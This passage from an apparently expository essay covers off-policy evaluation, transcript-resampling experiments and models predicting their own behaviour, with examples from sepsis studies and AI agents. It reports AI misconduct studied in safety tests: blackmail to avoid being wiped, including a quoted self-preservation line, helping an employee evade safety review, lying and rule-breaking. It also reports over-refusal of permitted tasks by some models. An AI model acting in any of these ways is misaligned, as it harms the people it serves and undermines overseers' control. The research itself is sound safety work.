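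Suppose three versions of the support agent have true harm rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, and an estimator puts them at 11%, 12% and 13%. The estimator ranks them correctly and the regret is zero, but every estimate is 10 percentage points too high. These estimates are good enough for choosing among the versions, but not for deciding whether any of them meets a limit of 2%.

The benchmark has an easier and a harder half. In the easier half, the records came from agents that had tried many things while learning, and the target policies had learned from those same records. In the harder half, the records came from sources such as human demonstrations, random behavior and experts with narrow habits, and the target policies had learned separately. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 for the easier half and 0.25 for the harder half. No method came close to perfect on any of the three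 measures.

The best method also changed between the halves. With the easier records, learned simulators and fitted Q evaluation clearly beat weighting. One version of fitted Q evaluation had the lowest absolute error and regret with the harder records, but weighting ranked the policies better. On a maze task with a four-legged robot, no method estimated the values well, and only weighting had a rank correlation consistently above zero.

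Two leading methods failed in different ways. On the tasks where it did badly, the learned simulator gave all the policies similar values, which might make an evaluator suspicious. Fitted Q evaluation severely overestimated poor policies, which is worse for a safety decision because it makes a harmful policy look acceptable.

Researchers still use these tasks. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) and *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) both tested new learned simulators on policies from the harder half. The most useful later benchmark for safety questions is *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023). For each task it uses 24 target policies, made from two learning algorithms with three settings each and four levels of added randomness. It also measures the risk of trying out the policies an estimator recommends.

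Suppose the company plans to pilot the three versions of its agent with the lowest estimated harm. One estimator's shortlist has true harm rates of 1%, 2% and 2%, and another's has rates of 1%, 2% and 30%. Both shortlists contain the best version, so their regret is the same, but piloting the second would do far more harm.

Since no estimator is best in every setting, *OPERA* (2024) combines several, giving more weight to those with lower estimated errors. It estimates the errors by resampling the records (the bootstrap). In a simulation of sepsis treatment, those estimates approached the true errors as the number of records grew. With real patients, nobody would know the true errors, and resampling cannot reveal a mistake that affects all the records in the same way.

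### Language-model agents in a learned world

The weights become extreme much sooner when the policy is a language model that writes its own actions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* sums the logarithms of the importance weights over a run to measure how far each new agent is from the records. Half of the new agents' actions were random. The sums reached 24 on a question-answering task, 18 on science experiments described in text, 35 on household chores in a text game and 28 on online shopping. A sum of 35 corresponds to a weight of about 1.6 quadrillion. On one version of the question-answering task, doubly robust estimates reached about $6\times10^{20}$, even though answers score between 0 and 1.

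The proposed alternative uses no weights and runs the new agent inside a world model, a learned imitation of the environment. To test it, the researchers took publicly released agents and made versions in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the actions were random. They ran every version in the real environment and compared the results with the estimates. Across six comparisons, the rank correlation between estimates and real results averaged 0.82 for the world model and was never below 0.67. It averaged 0.10 for fitted Q evaluation and 0.48 for a self-normalized form of weighting, but the good scores for weighting came largely from numbers too small for the computer to tell apart.

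The figure of 0.82 is less impressive than it looks because, in five of the six comparisons, the versions differed only in how randomly they acted. Going by the published scores, a rule that ranks agents lower the more randomly they act would average about 0.93 on those five, while the learned world model averages 0.82. The researchers had noticed a similar problem with fitted Q evaluation. Its usual form scored about 0.9 almost everywhere because its estimates automatically fell as randomness rose, so they changed the method to remove this advantage. A harder test would compare agents that differ in skill or caution.

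The estimated values were far too high. In the household game, one agent completed 25% of its tasks, but the estimate was 79%. The version that acted entirely at random completed none, but its estimate was 78%. If the outcome were harm instead of success, such a method would give a careful agent and a reckless one almost the same estimated rate of harm. The paper acknowledges that it tests ranking rather than the accuracy of the values, and suggests using the estimates to choose a few agents for a small live test.

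Agents' logs can also record a command the model didn't write, a problem that is rare in robots' logs. In one household run, the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1", although it was already there. The game software rejected this and substituted the closest permitted command it found, "go to cabinet 1". The log correctly shows what happened next, but an importance weight calculated from the model's probability of writing the recorded command would be based on a choice the model never made.

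### Matching answers by meaning

Companies that offer language models online often don't reveal how likely a model was to write a particular answer, and without those probabilities an evaluator cannot calculate importance weights. Xiang and colleagues instead weight the old answers so that, as a group, they are as close as possible in meaning to the new model's answers. Their method, OTROPE, has five small language models grade the answers of both models. It finds the graders' errors by comparing their grades of the old answers with people's grades, then uses a weighted average of those errors to correct the new model's grades.

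Suppose the judges' ratings imply that people would prefer the new model's answer to a rival's 70% of the time, but the ratings are 10 points too high for detailed answers and correct for brief ones. If 30% of the old model's answers are detailed, an unweighted correction subtracts 3 points, which gives 67%. But if 80% of the new model's answers are detailed, the right correction is 8 points, which gives 62%. OTROPE is meant to produce the second figure by giving the old model's detailed answers more weight.

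Xiang and colleagues tested this on two collections of human preferences between pairs of answers. In Chatbot Arena, the records were 1,600 graded answers from Koala-13B, an early open model. In RewardBench 2, they were 1,400 or 1,600 answers from three open models. The distance in the table compares a new answer's distance from the nearest recorded answer with its distance from the nearest other new answer. A value near 1 means the records cover the new answers well. The last four columns show the average error in percentage points.

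| Target | True win rate | Distance | OTROPE | Doubly robust | Unweighted correction | One large judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 60.7% | 0.98 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4 | 75.5% | 0.98 | 4.9 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 5.85 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 87.0% | 5.71 | 7.1 | 12.9 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in every row, but it was still off by about 10 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the target furthest from its records. That error varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. OTROPE's accuracy also depended on the length of the list of numbers representing each comparison. When Xiang and colleagues halved the list from 128 numbers to 64, the error for GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 1.0 to 7.6 points, almost as high as the doubly robust estimate's 8.1.

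The method assumes that the judges make similar errors on answers with similar meanings. This is reasonable for general quality but risky for safety. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* points out that standard ways of turning text into numbers can place two texts close together when they differ only by a "not". The method might then treat "delete the backup" and "do not delete the backup" as similar in meaning.

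### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to use these estimates in medicine concerned sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors support patients' blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow blood vessels), but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) learned a dosing policy from about 17,000 admissions to a Boston hospital and tested it on about 79,000 admissions elsewhere in the United States.

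Komorowski and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour steps, covering at most three days. They used 48 variables, such as blood pressure and age, to sort patients into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions at each step. The learning algorithm received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if not. From 500 candidate policies, the researchers chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value.

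They concluded that the policy's value was reliably higher than that of the doctors' decisions. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Mortality was lowest among patients who happened to receive the doses it recommended.

### Few matching patients and lucky doses

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses sepsis to explain how studies of this kind can mislead. One problem is that, as in other long records, few patients receive the action the policy recommends at every step. If doctors chose the recommended action half the time at each of the 18 steps in three days, only one patient in 262,144 would match the policy throughout, so even 79,000 admissions would probably contain none. In practice, many stays are shorter and doctors agree with the policy more often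 for some patients than for others, but a few patients can still determine most of the estimate.

Those patients may also be unusual. Doctors give little treatment to mildly ill patients, most of whom survive. A policy of never giving either treatment would closely match their care and so appear to do well. Gottesman and colleagues therefore warned against judging a policy by the survival of patients whose doses were close to its recommendations.

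Rare doses cause a different error. Suppose 70% of the patients in some state survive whatever dose they get, and doctors have used each of ten unusual doses on only five patients. The chance that all five survive on a particular dose is 17%, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is 84%. A learning algorithm that picks the dose with the highest survival rate will then pick one whose patients all survived by chance. Komorowski and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding the rarest doses, but when the minimum is only a few patients, chance can still easily make a dose look better than it is.

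Sometimes there are no patients at all, because, as Tamano notes, clinical guidelines can rule out a treatment for certain patients.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues examined the treatment the AI Clinician suggested for individual patients and questioned whether its recommendations made clinical sense. An experienced doctor can make this kind of check one patient at a time, without importance weights, but it shows only whether a recommendation looks reasonable, not whether it would save the patient.

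### Hidden causes

Data from more patients would help with rare doses but not with confounding, in which causes missing from the records influence both the treatment and the result. Voloshin and colleagues list confounding among the problems that research on these estimators had mostly ignored, and say it often arises when people rather than algorithms made the recorded decisions.

Suppose 200 patients have the same recorded measurements, but 100 of them look gravely ill to the doctor at the bedside. The doctor gives a high dose of vasopressor to 80 of those 100 and to 20 of the others. The high dose helps both groups.

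| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill: patients treated | 80 | 20 |
| Gravely ill: share who die | 40% | 50% |
| Less ill: patients treated | 20 | 80 |
| Less ill: share who die | 5% | 10% |
| Deaths in the records | 33 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Deaths if everyone got this dose | 22.5% | 30% |

In the records the high dose looks almost twice as deadly as the low one, although giving it to everyone would save 15 of the 200 patients. The kidney-stone figures showed the same kind of reversal, but an analyst could correct for the size of the stone because it was on file. An analyst can't make the same kind of correction here because the doctor's impression wasn't recorded.

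Weighting does not correct the error. Half of the patients in this recorded state got the high dose, so each of those who did has a weight of 2 under a policy that always gives it, and the estimated death rate is 33%. A model fitted to the same records and a doubly robust estimate would also give 33%. With records from a million patients treated in the same way, the estimate would be more precise but still wrong.

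The bias can also make a treatment look better than it is. If doctors withheld a demanding treatment from patients who looked too frail to survive it, those who received it would do better even if the treatment did nothing.

A language model's choices are easier to analyze in this respect because everything that influenced them, apart from random draws, was in the model's input. If a company keeps complete transcripts, those decisions have no hidden causes. The problem returns if the log keeps only a summary or if staff made some of the decisions. If the support company's staff deleted accounts only after a phone call that nobody recorded, their deletions could look much safer than the successor's would be.

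### The defenders' reply and the vasopressin study

Komorowski and colleagues answered questions about their work in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2019). They had presented the system as an aid for doctors, not a replacement, and had said from the start that it needed prospective testing, which follows new patients instead of using old records. They could also point to the cautious way they had chosen the policy and to the large second set of hospitals.

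A lower confidence bound allows for chance, but not for hidden causes. Testing in other hospitals guards against a policy that fits only one hospital's records. But if doctors everywhere give higher doses to patients who look worse, the same bias will appear in every hospital, so agreement between them is no evidence against it.

Septic shock is dangerously low blood pressure caused by sepsis. Doctors usually treat it first with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add a second one, vasopressin. In a later, narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to learn when to add vasopressin. They tested the resulting rule on further California patients and on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

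The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while doctors did so in 31%. It would also have started it earlier and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. Following the rule had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions, and patients whose treatment was similar to what the rule recommended had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, 19% lower odds would mean a death rate of about 35%.

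Deciding when to start one drug is simpler than choosing among 25 combinations of doses every four hours, so more patients' treatment matches the rule and the estimate depends less on a few patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues also adjusted for the recorded differences between patients. They could not adjust for what doctors saw and didn't write down, or for hospitals that start vasopressin early and also give better care in other ways. The narrow confidence interval does not account for possible error from either source. The gap between 87% and 31% means that the rule would give vasopressin to many patients of a kind who seldom received it.

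Both studies analyzed past treatment rather than assigning patients to follow their policies. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), including Komorowski, ran a prospective test in *Safety of Human-AI Cooperative Decision-Making Within Intensive Care*. They gave 38 intensive-care doctors treatment recommendations from an AI system in a simulated hospital room, and deliberately made some of the recommendations unsafe. Most of the doctors rejected the unsafe ones, and many asked for a senior colleague's help. This is evidence about whether doctors would catch a dangerous recommendation. Finding out whether a learned policy saves lives would take a trial that randomly assigns real patients to treatment with or without its advice. Randomization would also deal with the hidden causes.

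## Experiments that edit a model's transcript and run it again

An evaluator can put a language model in the same situation hundreds of times, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. This makes it possible to use counterfactual probing, the practice of placing a model in an altered or constructed situation to learn what it would do there. Many of these experiments start from the transcript of something the model has already done.

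### One change, many continuations

Suppose the support company tests the successor and finds a transcript in which the successor deleted a customer's account. The customer had written "I never use this any more", and an engineer suspects that this sentence led to the deletion. The engineer can test this in four steps.

1. Cut the transcript just before the agent's reply. The part before the cut is the prefix.
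2. Make a copy of the prefix without the suspect sentence, and change nothing else.
3. Draw 100 continuations from each version.
4. Compare how often the two versions lead to a deletion.

If the agent deletes the account in 60 of the unedited runs and 20 of the edited ones, the sentence raised the rate by about 40 percentage points, give or take 12. This estimate averages over the agent's random choices for one request, so it may not hold for other customers.

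A single edited run would show very little. If the agent deleted the account 60% of the time with or without the sentence, one run without it would still have a 40% chance of ending without a deletion. The original transcript can't replace the 100 unedited runs either. The engineer picked it because it ended in a deletion, so even an unedited rerun would tend to look safer than the original.

### Testing a stated motive

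*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the reasons a model writes in its chain of thought before acting cause what it does. In the test scenario, an AI email assistant learns from a company's inbox that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail, then drew 100 continuations for each sentence. Another language model sorted the results into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

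After a sentence is deleted, the model may express the same idea again a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stopped appearing. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence.

They then compared the results of runs in which the idea never reappeared with the results when the sentence was present. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

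$$D=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

where $P_i$ is the share of runs with result $i$ when the idea is absent and $Q_i$ is the share when the sentence is present. It is zero if the shares are the same. For self-preservation statements it was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With just two equally likely results, that would be a change of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formulated a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat, had larger effects.

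The figures may overstate the effect of plans. A run in which no plan for blackmail ever appears has probably already turned toward some other action, so keeping only those runs selects for harmless endings. The same selection would tend to exaggerate the effect of self-preservation statements, though that effect was tiny anyway.

That finding doesn't rule out that the models had a drive to preserve themselves. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, so removing a sentence about survival did not remove the threat. Macar and colleagues also observed only the models' text, which they acknowledge may not match what happens inside the models.

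### Sentences the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues also added sentences that might discourage blackmail, for instance by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern, and did the same in a whistleblowing scenario. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model's reasoning in other runs. All of these are off-policy, meaning the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. For comparison, the researchers had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

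Most of the off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Sentences the model had written for that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behavior. The table shows what happened immediately after the insertion.

| Source of the sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | Changed plan: blackmail | Changed plan: whistleblowing |
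|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 64.7% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 64.2% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| Same model, same point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 67.4% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as its own sentences did, but they had little effect on how the runs ended. The model apparently often returned to its earlier plan. Unfamiliar style can't fully explain this, because sentences the same model had written in other runs were no more effective than handwritten ones.

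There is also a more basic reason why such text is weak evidence about what a model would do. From any point in a transcript, the model's chance of doing harm is

$$\Pr(\text{harm})=\sum_s \Pr(s)\,\Pr(\text{harm}\mid s),$$

where $s$ runs over the sentences it might write next. If the model would write a certain sentence once in a billion runs, what it does afterwards hardly affects the total. An experiment that inserts this sentence measures $\Pr(\text{harm}\mid s)$ accurately for a case that almost never arises. The exception is when someone else can put the text there. If an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply, the evaluator should test exactly that.

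### Models that repair or disown an edit

An edit may have little effect because the model notices and corrects it. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. They cut each chain of thought at five points, made one of seven changes, and sampled eight continuations each time, about 2.9 million in total. The changes included random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact and a paraphrase of the reasoning so far.

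The models mostly recovered. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer for nearly every problem. The smallest model did worst, and early edits did more damage than late ones. Recovering from the Wikipedia paragraph, however, made the reasoning 53% to 665% longer than the original, depending on the model.

Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", seem to help the model recover from an edit. They appeared in about 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning, became much more common after most edits, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing removed them, and only about 8% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt. It also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including inserting false facts, even though it kept the meaning. An engineer who rewrites part of a transcript should therefore also test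 a rewrite that changes only the wording.

These problems had definite answers, which let a model check an inserted claim against the question. A model deciding whether to send a threatening email can't check a suggestion this way, so it may recover less reliably from a bad one.

Models can also sometimes tell that they didn't write some of the text in their own turn. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text favoring the opposite answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn.

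When asked whether someone had inserted any of its text, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. With the strongest prompting tested, it identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. It returned to its original preference in about 49% of the runs with altered reasoning.

The model often resisted an insertion without identifying it, or identified it but went along with it. With altered reasoning, the first happened in 25% of runs and the second in 11%. When the insertion was at the start of the reply, the figures were 12% and 28%. Asking a model whether it noticed an edit is therefore a poor way to find out whether the edit influenced it.

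Some safety tests begin with a transcript of misconduct and check whether the model continues it. A model might refuse to continue misconduct that it recognizes as someone else's, but still misbehave on its own. In one such test, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier turns in 88% of transcripts. Wang and colleagues had no examples of serious misconduct that the model had produced itself, so they could not check how often it would wrongly disown those. In a separate test on programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 sometimes based its judgment on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in the text.

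### Explanations as predictions

Editing the user's message avoids attributing words to the model that it didn't write. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) used such edits to test explanations of what models do. By its standard, a good explanation helps us predict how the model will behave when the prompt changes.

An automated pipeline tested each model on 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations. It drew 30 responses to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 looked for surprising behavior that occurred in at least 30% of them. For each case, the pipeline then ran around 10 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt and 30 new responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrongly said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The input names caused the mistake,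 which appeared in 26 of 30 responses with the original names but in only 1 of 30 when the inputs were called "a" and "b". Removing the surrounding program made little difference.

In one case more directly related to safety, a model helped an employee secretly avoid a safety review and legal oversight. The investigator traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

For Gemma, the pipeline produced 1,408 investigations, from which Karvonen and colleagues selected 1,294 clear claims that a particular edit would or would not matter. They counted an edit as mattering if it changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points and as not mattering if the change was at most 15, and they left out everything in between. The gap is useful because 30 responses give only a rough estimate of the rate. If a behavior occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, the measured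 rates will still differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time, but almost never by 50.

They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcripts and asked it to predict which edits would matter. It correctly identified 73% of the edits that mattered and 74% of those that didn't. Given a random edit of each kind, it rated the one that mattered as more likely to matter 81% of the time. A coin flip would give 50% for each of these figures. Three tools for reading Gemma's internal activations did not improve the predictions.

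A capable reader of a transcript is therefore wrong about one clear-cut case in four, and would probably do worse on the ambiguous cases the researchers left out. Written reasoning can also point to the wrong cause. When the researchers ran the pipeline on a reasoning model, one prompt was to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its reasoning it attributed this to the show's popularity. But when the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

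Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect the models' own behavior. The trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8. But a different model trained on the same data did equally well, so the result is not evidence that a model has special knowledge of itself.

The requirement that a behavior occur at least 30% of the time excludes the rare failures that matter most for safety. Even without this requirement, samples of 30 responses would almost never contain them.

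### Separating risk from permission

Controlled edits can also show whether an agent responds to what a task would do or only to how it looks. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of each task in *AgentBoundary*, using the same tools and similar steps. They varied separately whether the task looked risky and whether it was permitted. A set for the support company might look like this.

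| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks routine** | Close the accounts of customers who asked to leave | Close a list of "inactive" accounts that really belong to customers who complained |
| **Looks risky** | Permanently erase the accounts of customers who complained, all of whom requested it in writing | Erase the accounts of customers who complained, to silence them |

The agent may learn the decisive fact only while working, for example by opening the records of the "inactive" accounts. The full test had 4,000 tasks in 1,000 sets of four. Yang and colleagues ran it on 14 models and three agent programs built around a model. The table gives the results for some of the models on the two kinds of task where appearances mislead.

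| Model | Completed permitted tasks that looked risky | Acted safely on forbidden tasks that looked routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

If a test had only forbidden tasks, GPT-5.5 would look almost perfect, but so would an agent that never did anything. The permitted tasks show that much of GPT-5.5's safety comes with a reluctance to do legitimate work. SmolLM3-3B handled only 2.6% of tasks correctly across all four versions, probably because it couldn't do most of them rather than because it was too cautious.

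The percentages depend on automatic judges, which scored each run from 0 to 3 and counted a score of 2 or more as a pass. Human scores were within one point of the judges' in 91.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 96.7% for risk. This is a lenient test of agreement, because a single point can separate a pass from a fail.

Yang and colleagues also trained a second model to rewrite the agent's current thought just before each action. Across ten configurations, this raised completion of permitted tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine by 5.4 points. GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, up from 28.7%, but its safety across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. The agent did not write the revised thoughts, so off-policy text can have a large effect, at least when it fits the context and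 the agent receives it at every step.

### What this very run would have been

Suppose the successor deleted a customer's account, and the customer asks whether it would have kept the account if the message had not included "I never use this any more". Sampling fresh continuations can't answer this, because the run with the edited message has to use the same random draws as the original.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. One way to do this is to draw a random number for each possible token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and add it to the natural logarithm of the token's probability. The software then picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with exactly the probability the model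 gave it, and the random numbers can be saved and reused. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to generate alternative text this way. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same approach for student writing, recording the random numbers, changing the prompt and replaying them.

Suppose the successor's next token decides whether it answers, deletes the account or passes the request on.

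| | Answer | Delete | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability with the original message | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Total with the original message | −0.31 | **0.30** | −1.90 |
| Probability without the sentence | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Total without the sentence | **−0.02** | −0.80 | −1.90 |

With these random numbers, the agent deleted the account but would have answered if the sentence had been missing. With a random number of 3.0 for "delete", it would have deleted the account either way. Of all the runs that deleted the account with the original message, a third would still have deleted it without the sentence, compared with 10% of fresh draws. No run that originally answered would have switched to deletion, because removing the sentence makes answering more likely relative to deleting. This property is called counterfactual stability.

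If nobody saved the random numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues' method can infer numbers that would have produced the observed text. Many sets of numbers usually fit, so the method gives a range of possible alternatives. The result still depends on the assumption that the software picks tokens this way.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows that when an agent takes several steps, which step seems to matter can depend on whether the rerun uses fresh random draws or the saved ones. In a simplified version of the paper's example, the agent first tosses a coin that affects nothing. It then looks something up and gets 0 or 1 with equal probability. Finally, it acts, copying the lookup result nine times in ten and doing the opposite otherwise. The outcome is the average of the lookup result and the action. In the run under study, both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

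If we redraw the coin toss and everything after it, the average outcome falls to 0.5. Redrawing the lookup has the same effect, so the useless toss seems as important as the lookup. If we instead reuse the saved randomness for the later steps, changing the toss has no effect, while redrawing the lookup still lowers the average to 0.5. We can also solve this problem without saved randomness by using a resampled control, which keeps the original toss and redraws everything after it. The control's average is also 0.5, so the toss makes no difference.

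Saved luck can mislead in another way. In one run in ten, the action is the opposite of the lookup, and the outcome is 0.5. Changing the lookup also flips the action, so the two are still opposites and the outcome is still 0.5. The lookup therefore appears to have no effect. Mahale warns against concluding that a step did nothing because changing it in a single run produced no change in the outcome.

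Chance events in the environment also affect what happens, and they can't simply be saved for a rerun. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an agent that configures a mobile network and asked what would have happened if its operator had given a different instruction. They reused the model's random numbers, inferred the network's hidden conditions from its actual performance, and ran the new instruction in a simulator. The average error was 46% lower for connection speeds and 33% lower for delays than when the agent was rerun on the actual network with new randomness. They could measure this only because the "actual" network was a more detailed simulator, which they could restart under identical conditions.

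### Matching words or matching actions

Reusing each token's sampling noise in the edited run can give strange results when the same token means something different there. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, give the example of a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. If the scene is changed to a lion in the jungle, option 2 is to face the lion. The token method makes "2" more likely in the new scene because the agent chose "2" before, so the agent's cautious choice counts as evidence that it would act recklessly.

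Pona and colleagues instead label each action by its meaning, here cautious or courageous. They infer what the cautious choice in the first scene implies about caution in the second, then choose among the actions that fit. The method needs only samples from the model, not its internal probabilities. In tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, its alternatives were closer in meaning to the original actions than the token method's were. But that comparison favors their method, which is designed to preserve meaning.

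If the software saved its random numbers, replaying them shows what the program would have printed, even if the agent then faces the lion. The abstract method instead estimates what the agent would have done if its caution had carried over to the new scene. This estimate also depends on how actions are labeled. If the support company labels actions only as "closes the account" or "keeps it open", the method treats archiving an account and erasing it as the same action, although the customer can recover only an archived account.

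## Asking models what they would do

Rerunning a model requires a situation to put it in, and building one can be dangerous or take a lot of work. Asking the model what it would do takes much less. The support company could describe a request to the successor and ask, "Out of 100 requests like this, in how many would you delete the account?" The reply would be a single number. By contrast, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) ran each task eight times, with up to 40 steps per run, to measure how often agents break an airline's booking rules. It then tested whether models' answers about what they would do predict such measurements.

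### Nine evaluations and their controls

One of the nine evaluations measured accuracy on exam questions. The others covered demographic bias, using forbidden tools under pressure, giving up a correct answer when a user disagrees, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, breaking an airline's rules, transferring its customers to a person, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The twelve model entries were six small or mid-sized models, plus two entries each for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, one with reasoning and one without.

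Each evaluation had several conditions. In the one where users disagreed with correct answers, for example, each condition was an exam subject, and the measured rate was the share of correct answers the model gave up. Blandfort and Pawar scored a model's predictions by their correlation with the measured rates across conditions. A model that predicted the same number for every condition scored 0. Llama-3.3-70B did this, predicting that it would not give up a correct answer in any subject.

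| Who predicts, and about whom | Information given | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model, about the model | The same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
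| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself (averaged) | The exact test items | 0.35 |
| Nobody (other models' measured behavior, averaged) | None | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself worked about as well as asking the general question, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. Blandfort and Pawar also found that a model's answers correlated with its own behavior at 0.27 and with other models' behavior at 0.25. Karvonen and colleagues had similarly found that a different model predicted the effects of edits as well as the model that had learned to predict its own.

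Averaging several models' answers cancels some of their individual errors, which may explain part of the 0.35. The 0.53 depends on having measured other models in the same conditions, so this method can't be used for a situation nobody has built. Frontier models did not describe themselves more accurately than smaller models did, although the data could not rule out a modest improvement.

### How much there was to predict

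A low correlation might only mean that the measurements were noisy. If a model gives up 30% of its correct answers in some subject, a test of 20 correct answers will often give 20% or 40%. Even a perfect predictor would then have a correlation below 1, and the correlation it would reach is called the noise ceiling.

Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceiling by simulating pairs of each set of measurements. If the two simulated sets correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$. It is higher than 0.64 because both simulated sets contain noise, while a perfect prediction contains none. They discarded cases where the ceiling was below about 0.71. In the rest, predictions by models that had seen the exact items typically reached 27% of the ceiling, compared with 69% when other models' measured behavior was used as the prediction.

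Self-knowledge also has little to add where all models behave alike. Let $r$ be the correlation between a model's behavior and the average of the others, and $c$ the noise ceiling. The share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is then

$$1-\left(\frac rc\right)^2.$$

With $r=0.6$ and $c=0.8$, it is 44%. For exam accuracy it was only about 4%, because models tend to find the same subjects hard. For the airline's rules it was about 97%, so there was plenty for a model to know about itself. Even with the exact items, though, the correlation was only 0.11. This correlation is a rough estimate, since each model had only seven conditions in that test.

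The method cannot score a model that always behaves well. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did nothing harmful in any of the 24 blackmail, leaking and lethal-inaction conditions. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave these cases out because there was no variation to predict, even though a prediction of 0% would have been accurate.

### A flattering bias

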